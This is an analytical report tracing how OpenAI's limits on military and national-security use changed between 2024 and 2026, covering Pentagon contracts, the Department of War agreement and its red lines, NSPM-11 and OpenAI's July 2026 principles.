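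Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the outset and expected the work to finish in July 2026. An official at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which managed the contract, said the work would include prototypes of AI agents that carry out routine tasks with some independence.

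The Pentagon and OpenAI described the work differently. The Pentagon said the prototypes would serve "both warfighting and enterprise domains", using "enterprise" to mean office functions. *Introducing OpenAI for Government* (OpenAI, 2025), the post that launched the company's program for public agencies, emphasized administration: health care for service members and their families, data on military purchasing, and cyber defense. It did not mention warfighting. It said every use had to comply with OpenAI's policies, and an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that these prohibited "the development or use of weapons". That is stricter than the October 2024 statement, which mentioned only developing weapons.

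More of the terms became public in September 2026, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages about the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four contracts anticipated refining the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". The companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and in return would comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf called the forecasting a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessments.

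Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, concluded from the documents that engineers were working closely with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contract language quoted by The Intercept is broad enough to allow such work, but it does not establish that OpenAI's models were used for it in 2025, and the government heavily redacted many of the pages. The documents more strongly support criticism of OpenAI's openness. In October 2024 the company had said it wanted to help set norms "with transparency and care", yet the public learned these terms more than a year late, and only because a news outlet sued.

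OpenAI for Government also brought the company's existing public-sector work under one name. Its list of established collaborations included the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. The list omitted USAID, though OpenAI had cited its work with the agency in October 2024 as an example that fit its mission. The Trump administration was dismantling USAID by then, so the agency's use of ChatGPT presumably ended with it.

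### OpenAI for Countries and the meaning of "democratic"

In October 2024, OpenAI had offered to support "allied countries" without saying which ones qualified. It proposed a criterion in March 2025, when its submission to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan discussed export rules for AI chips. Under the rules at the time, only 18 close allies could import the chips without limits, and even Poland and Israel faced caps. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that OpenAI wanted to add countries to the top group if they committed to using AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens". Under that wording, a country would not have to be a democracy, since an autocracy can also give its citizens more freedom.

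The company launched OpenAI for Countries in May. It offered to help governments build data centers, provide their citizens with a customized ChatGPT and set up funds for local start-ups. Partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center project, and OpenAI would coordinate the arrangements with the American government. These infrastructure deals showed which governments OpenAI was willing to treat as partners in "democratic AI", but they did not test the October review because they were not defense contracts.

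In *Introducing OpenAI for Countries*, OpenAI (2025) defined that term as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". It gave three examples:

- people are free to choose how they work with AI and direct it;
- governments do not use AI to "amass control";
- a free market ensures competition.

The United Arab Emirates became the first partner that same month. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the program as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". Sherwood News pointed out that the UAE is a monarchy with a history of human rights violations and questioned how a country's AI project could be "sovereign" if Washington in effect had to approve it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued at a forum in Malaysia that the program would help countries determine their own future in AI, since most could not afford to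 build a competitor themselves (Fortune, 2025). This is a reason to offer the UAE data centers, but it does not make a partnership with a monarchy democratic.

Critics had already questioned the label "democratic AI". Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted wide disagreement over what the term meant and raised the question of how far OpenAI would customize ChatGPT for each government. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the company wanted to protect "individual freedoms". Hendrix quoted Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warned that partnerships with states make it harder to protect human rights against government demands. He also quoted Marietje Schaake, a Stanford scholar and former member of the European Parliament, who argued that American technology companies were helping to undermine democracy by supporting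 the Trump administration.

The Intercept made the most direct objection in *Whose National Security?* (2025), an article about OpenAI's March submission, arguing that OpenAI had left "democratic values" largely undefined "beyond their American-ness". The submission partly supports this reading, since OpenAI wanted partner countries to follow "democratic principles set out by the US government". Under that standard, a new administration could change what counts as democratic.

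OpenAI's spokesperson replied that working closely with the American government was "critical to advancing our mission" and that the United States was "uniquely positioned to help shape global norms". This explains why OpenAI works with Washington but does not define democratic values. The Intercept's criticism is less accurate for the May post, because its example about governments amassing control sets a standard that does not depend on American approval. The UAE would have been hard to justify as a first choice if OpenAI had applied that standard strictly.

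## How OpenAI's limits changed in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the American military use its models on classified networks, published principles for national-security work and revised its usage policies to match them. The October 2024 statement had prohibited certain kinds of harm, while the newer rules mostly concern whether a use is lawful and whether a human is in charge of it.

### The usage policies as they now stand

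The policies in force since 20 November 2026, which OpenAI posted a month earlier, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use" and explicitly cover conventional weapons. They also forbid violence and destroying or breaching another's property or systems. All three prohibitions from October 2024 therefore remain in some form, and the one on weapons is broader. Customers need OpenAI's review and approval before using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence.

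Most of this wording is at least a year older. The previous version, in effect from 29 October 2025, had the same weapons rule and required approval for national-security and intelligence purposes. The 2026 revision added law enforcement to those purposes. It also extended a rule against automating high-stakes decisions without human review to other "actions", such as transactions and submissions.

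More importantly, the revision added a passage that lets OpenAI exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions" case by case, for example for national security. OpenAI does not say which restrictions. Exempted partners must still follow the July 2026 principles on human judgment, mass domestic surveillance and evasion of the law, but those principles do not ban weapons work. OpenAI could now apparently permit a defense ministry to develop a weapon, whereas in October 2024 it said its prohibition applied to "anyone". The passage may only put existing practice into writing, since the Anduril partnership already required a generous reading of the rules.

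OpenAI also addressed resellers, which it had ignored in 2024. A company now needs OpenAI's approval to give others direct access to its models. This rule might have given OpenAI some control over sales like Microsoft's to Africa Command. But OpenAI approves the platform, not each buyer. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) also keeps permissions in existing agreements in force.

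### The agreement with the Department of War

In October 2024, OpenAI promised to evaluate each potential use of its models. On 9 February 2026, it announced that the military would get ChatGPT through a Pentagon program called GenAI.mil. Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor, in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, that the Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses" and that OpenAI accepted after months of deliberation about whether its employees would tolerate the deal. Such a clause lets the customer pick the uses after signing, which made OpenAI's 2024 promise harder to keep. But OpenAI kept the public version's standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests.

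The agreement of 27 February extended to classified networks. Anthropic had just failed to reach a similar deal because it wanted contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department of War later labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision that a federal judge overturned in August.

In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company announced three "red lines":

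- no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance;
- no use to direct autonomous weapons systems;
- no use for high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system.

OpenAI's published contract language is weaker than the red line on weapons. It lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes". It prohibits using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but does not ban any particular weapon. If no rule requires human control over a given weapon, the published clause does not prohibit the Department from letting the model direct it.

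OpenAI answered that the contract was only one layer of protection. The models run only in the cloud, and the company argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. It kept "full discretion" over its safety stack (the refusal training and misuse classifiers around the model) and said this would let it verify independently that nobody crossed the red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would also stay involved. OpenAI said it had previously held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready.

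The cloud restriction is an obstacle to putting a model inside a drone that must work without a network connection, but it doesn't stop a headquarters from using one to rank targets. The engineers are also an ambiguous safeguard, because they might notice misuse but their main task is to make the system useful to the military. A contract document that The Intercept obtained describes them as helping government staff install and use the system, and allows OpenAI to send them to "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands.

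### Objections to the agreement

The published contract language on surveillance protected "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that this left out the location records, browsing data and financial details that the government can buy from data brokers. Katrina Mulligan said on X that the Pentagon had no legal authority to obtain or analyze such data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) contradicted her, citing a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described these purchases. Senator Ron Wyden, who had investigated the purchases, said the Pentagon had bought and analyzed Americans' data for years.

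Altman asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract, and OpenAI announced two additional clauses on 2 March. One bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other records the Department's understanding that this ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement.

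The additions largely close the gap on purchased data, but they depend on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An agency that monitors foreigners often collects Americans' messages too, and it can call that collection incidental. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, also doubted that the Pentagon would count it as "surveillance" to compile dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his reading of the undefined word is plausible. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could settle such doubts only by releasing the contract. Mulligan told one critic on X that she was not obliged to share the contract's language.

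Critics also objected that most of the limits follow existing law, which the government can change or interpret generously. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes to those rules would not loosen it. The published excerpt supports this most clearly for Directive 3000.09, because it cites the version of 25 January 2023. The excerpt does not specify a version of the "Department policy" that determines when a human must control a weapon. Even if the rules are fixed, the Department can still interpret them in its own favor.

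OpenAI's October 2024 statement promised a "careful, measured approach" to national-security partnerships. On 2 March, Altman conceded to employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of robotics, resigned that week. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s head of robotics resigns over Pentagon deal* quotes her as objecting to an announcement made "without the guardrails defined", not to defense work as such. The March additions support her objection, since OpenAI was still negotiating a central limit after it had announced the deal.

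In September, another dispute arose over the safety stack. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) described a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version of the contract with the same number. OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The Department later said the phrase was in no active contract with the company.

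The evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, but not that OpenAI agreed to the phrase. The Pentagon's preference gives outsiders a reason to care who controls the safety stack. The agreement of 27 February also has a section on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted its text.

### NSPM-11 and the end of the White House framework

The White House framework that OpenAI had welcomed in October 2024 lasted until 5 June 2026, when President Trump issued NSPM-11. That White House memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework.

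NSPM-11 keeps some general limits. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. The memorandum also gave officials 90 days, until early September, to write a new policy for AI in national security systems. The update to Directive 3000.09 that it ordered was still pending in July, when *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, argued for tighter definitions.

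The memorandum also restricts suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring read this as an order to drop AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products" (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The text is somewhat narrower, because it concerns control over a working system and repeated conduct. A company that negotiates a limit before deployment and then leaves the system alone might comply.

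OpenAI said that under its February agreement it would run and update its own classifiers. A new classifier that blocks requests the model used to answer could count as degrading or modifying the system. OpenAI also said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, which would prevent further use. The two documents are compatible if the Department approves each significant update, but then OpenAI no longer has full discretion over its safeguards. In its July principles, OpenAI calls for technical safeguards but does not repeat its February claim to full discretion over them.

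### The July 2026 principles

OpenAI published its principles on 8 July, a month after NSPM-11. According to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company held listening sessions with employees and hired David Kris, a national-security expert, to help run the process and give his independent judgment. The principles apply to existing work, including the agreement with the Department of War. They are several times longer than the October 2024 statement and answer many of the questions it left open.

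| Subject | October 2024 statement | July 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Harming people, destroying property, developing weapons | Mass domestic surveillance; high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment; evading law or oversight |
| Human judgment | No requirement | Required for the use of force and other high-stakes decisions |
| Choice of allies | "Allied countries", with no criteria | Alliance is not enough; democracy, rights and oversight also count |
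| Review | Two named teams lead a review of each use | A "set process" whose decisions become precedents |
| Oversight | Government uses should have oversight, but no overseer is named | Government overseers with authority, expertise and access |

The new list of prohibited uses omits all three prohibitions from 2024, so they now depend on the usage policies, where OpenAI can grant exceptions. OpenAI now addresses surveillance, which it had not mentioned in October 2024. It rejects domestic monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained", retaliation against people for exercising their rights, and the use of inferred traits such as religion to disadvantage them. The last two resemble prohibitions in the framework that NSPM-11 had just removed. The rule on domestic monitoring does not cover surveillance of foreigners abroad, and a government might satisfy it by authorizing and limiting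 its monitoring.

The principles are clearly better than the 2024 values on human judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that a person who formally approves a decision may defer to the machine or lack the time to check it. It therefore wants human control to be "meaningful in practice", and it requires AI to be reliable enough for its purpose, which the 2024 values did not.

OpenAI also stopped treating allies and democracies as the same group. It accepts that some important allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and says that strategic alignment alone should not decide those cases. It can narrow, suspend or end a partnership over sustained misalignment. The partners OpenAI named in July for its cyber-defense program, including Canada, Japan, Germany and Poland, are all democracies, so they do not show how it would treat an ally that is not one. OpenAI says it expects to work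 with the US government because the United States is its home jurisdiction. No American use may conflict with the principles, but OpenAI does not set out a similar test for whether the US government qualifies as a partner.

OpenAI now compares its review to common law, in which documented decisions build up "case law" that clarifies the rules. This would fix a weakness of the 2024 review, for which OpenAI promised no such record. But OpenAI plans to share the precedents only inside the company, and it no longer names the teams in charge of the review.

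Oversight now belongs mainly to government officials. OpenAI says it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee them, which is firmer than anything in the 2024 text. It also accepts that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with its assurance in February that it could verify compliance independently.

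### Targeting and offensive operations

The largest change from 2024 concerns the use of force. The principles "do not categorically exclude" intelligence operations or offensive and defensive military operations. OpenAI argues against drawing the line between offense and defense because the same capability can serve either, depending on purpose and context. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI is abandoning the distinction that executives had used to justify the Anduril partnership.

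OpenAI does not rule out targeting. Systems that automate substantial parts of targeting need "heightened scrutiny", and reviewers should consider the system's role, how close it is to the use of force, and whether humans can manage it effectively.

These tests partly resolve the case of the army that wants a model to rank targets for an officer's approval. Under the 2024 rules, that case depended on what "harm people" meant. Under the July principles, the army's plan to kill people on the list is no longer a reason to refuse, and OpenAI would ask whether the officer actually judges each target. The project would probably pass if the officer has an hour for each target, sees the underlying reports and often rejects the model's suggestions. It should fail if the officer has twenty seconds per target and approves nearly all of them, even though a human formally makes every decision.

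The army might then propose to drop individual approvals. OpenAI says that appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but that humans must make informed choices about the type of target, area, duration and other constraints. A commander could perhaps authorize a system to strike any rocket launcher in a certain valley for six hours. The principles don't rule this out, but February's red line against directing autonomous weapons does if taken literally.

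OpenAI describes the February restrictions as "consistent with" the principles. They are, in the sense that a strict contract can fit within a looser policy, but the principles do not oblige OpenAI to put the same red line in its next contract. The two are easy to confuse. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late November that the July principles bar the military from using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but that phrase comes from the February red lines, which OpenAI repeated in the post accompanying the principles.

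The usage policies complicate the targeting case because they ban the "use" of weapons without an exception. CSIS argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If it does, the army would need one of the new case-by-case exceptions. Under a narrower definition of a weapon, the army would need only the approval required of every national-security customer.

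### OpenAI's account of the change

OpenAI calls the principles "an evolution in our approach", driven by changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats. But two months earlier, in a reply to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its belief in clear governance frameworks for military AI was "consistent with OpenAI's long-standing approach". It said that its policies had long prohibited automating high-stakes national-security decisions without human review.

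The letter repeats, almost word for word, the 2024 argument that AI can help democracies protect people and deter aggression. OpenAI's limits changed much more than its reasons. The October 2024 statement had no rule on automated decisions, and in 2024 OpenAI presented a single set of prohibitions for everyone. The letter instead describes the usage policies as restrictions on "commercial users" and discusses the Department of War separately, under the three red lines. "Evolution" is the more accurate word for this change, but changing threats don't fully explain it, because OpenAI had also accepted a customer's demand to allow use for all lawful purposes.

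OpenAI also argues that many of these questions should be decided through the democratic process, and it supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had endorsed draft rules requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That phrase already appears in Directive 3000.09 and closely matches OpenAI's own standard, so such a law would probably require little of the company beyond what it has already promised.

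### The oversight initiative and later criticism

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a program to help the public bodies that supervise national-security agencies. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (OpenAI, 2026) commits $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI products. Over the following year, OpenAI plans to test tools that let authorized reviewers examine the records behind an AI-assisted decision, such as the model's inputs and outputs. The reviewers, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings.

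This is the most practical step OpenAI has taken on the accountability value it stated in 2024. An inspector general cannot judge a decision without knowing what the model contributed to it. But the sum is small next to a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The program also relies on agencies keeping usable records and letting reviewers see them. Only authorized officials would see the findings, so the public would still have to take the results on trust.

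Since July, critics have focused more on OpenAI's contracts than on its principles. Sophia Goodfriend told The Intercept in September that the Pentagon documents cast "some doubt on the supposed contractual limits", because the companies had agreed to work on "autonomous systems" well before they announced red lines about them. OpenAI replied that its tools refuse uses that cross those lines and that the signed agreement contains the restrictions. The government redacted the agreement's entire "System Oversight" section, which might show how anyone checks that the limits are followed.

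Heidy Khlaaf raised a different objection, which would apply even if the contract were strict. She told The Intercept it was worrying that private companies could make decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including which guardrails constrain a military. OpenAI says much the same in its principles. But Congress has not yet settled these limits, and for now OpenAI and the Department of War are setting many of them in a contract that the public cannot read in full.
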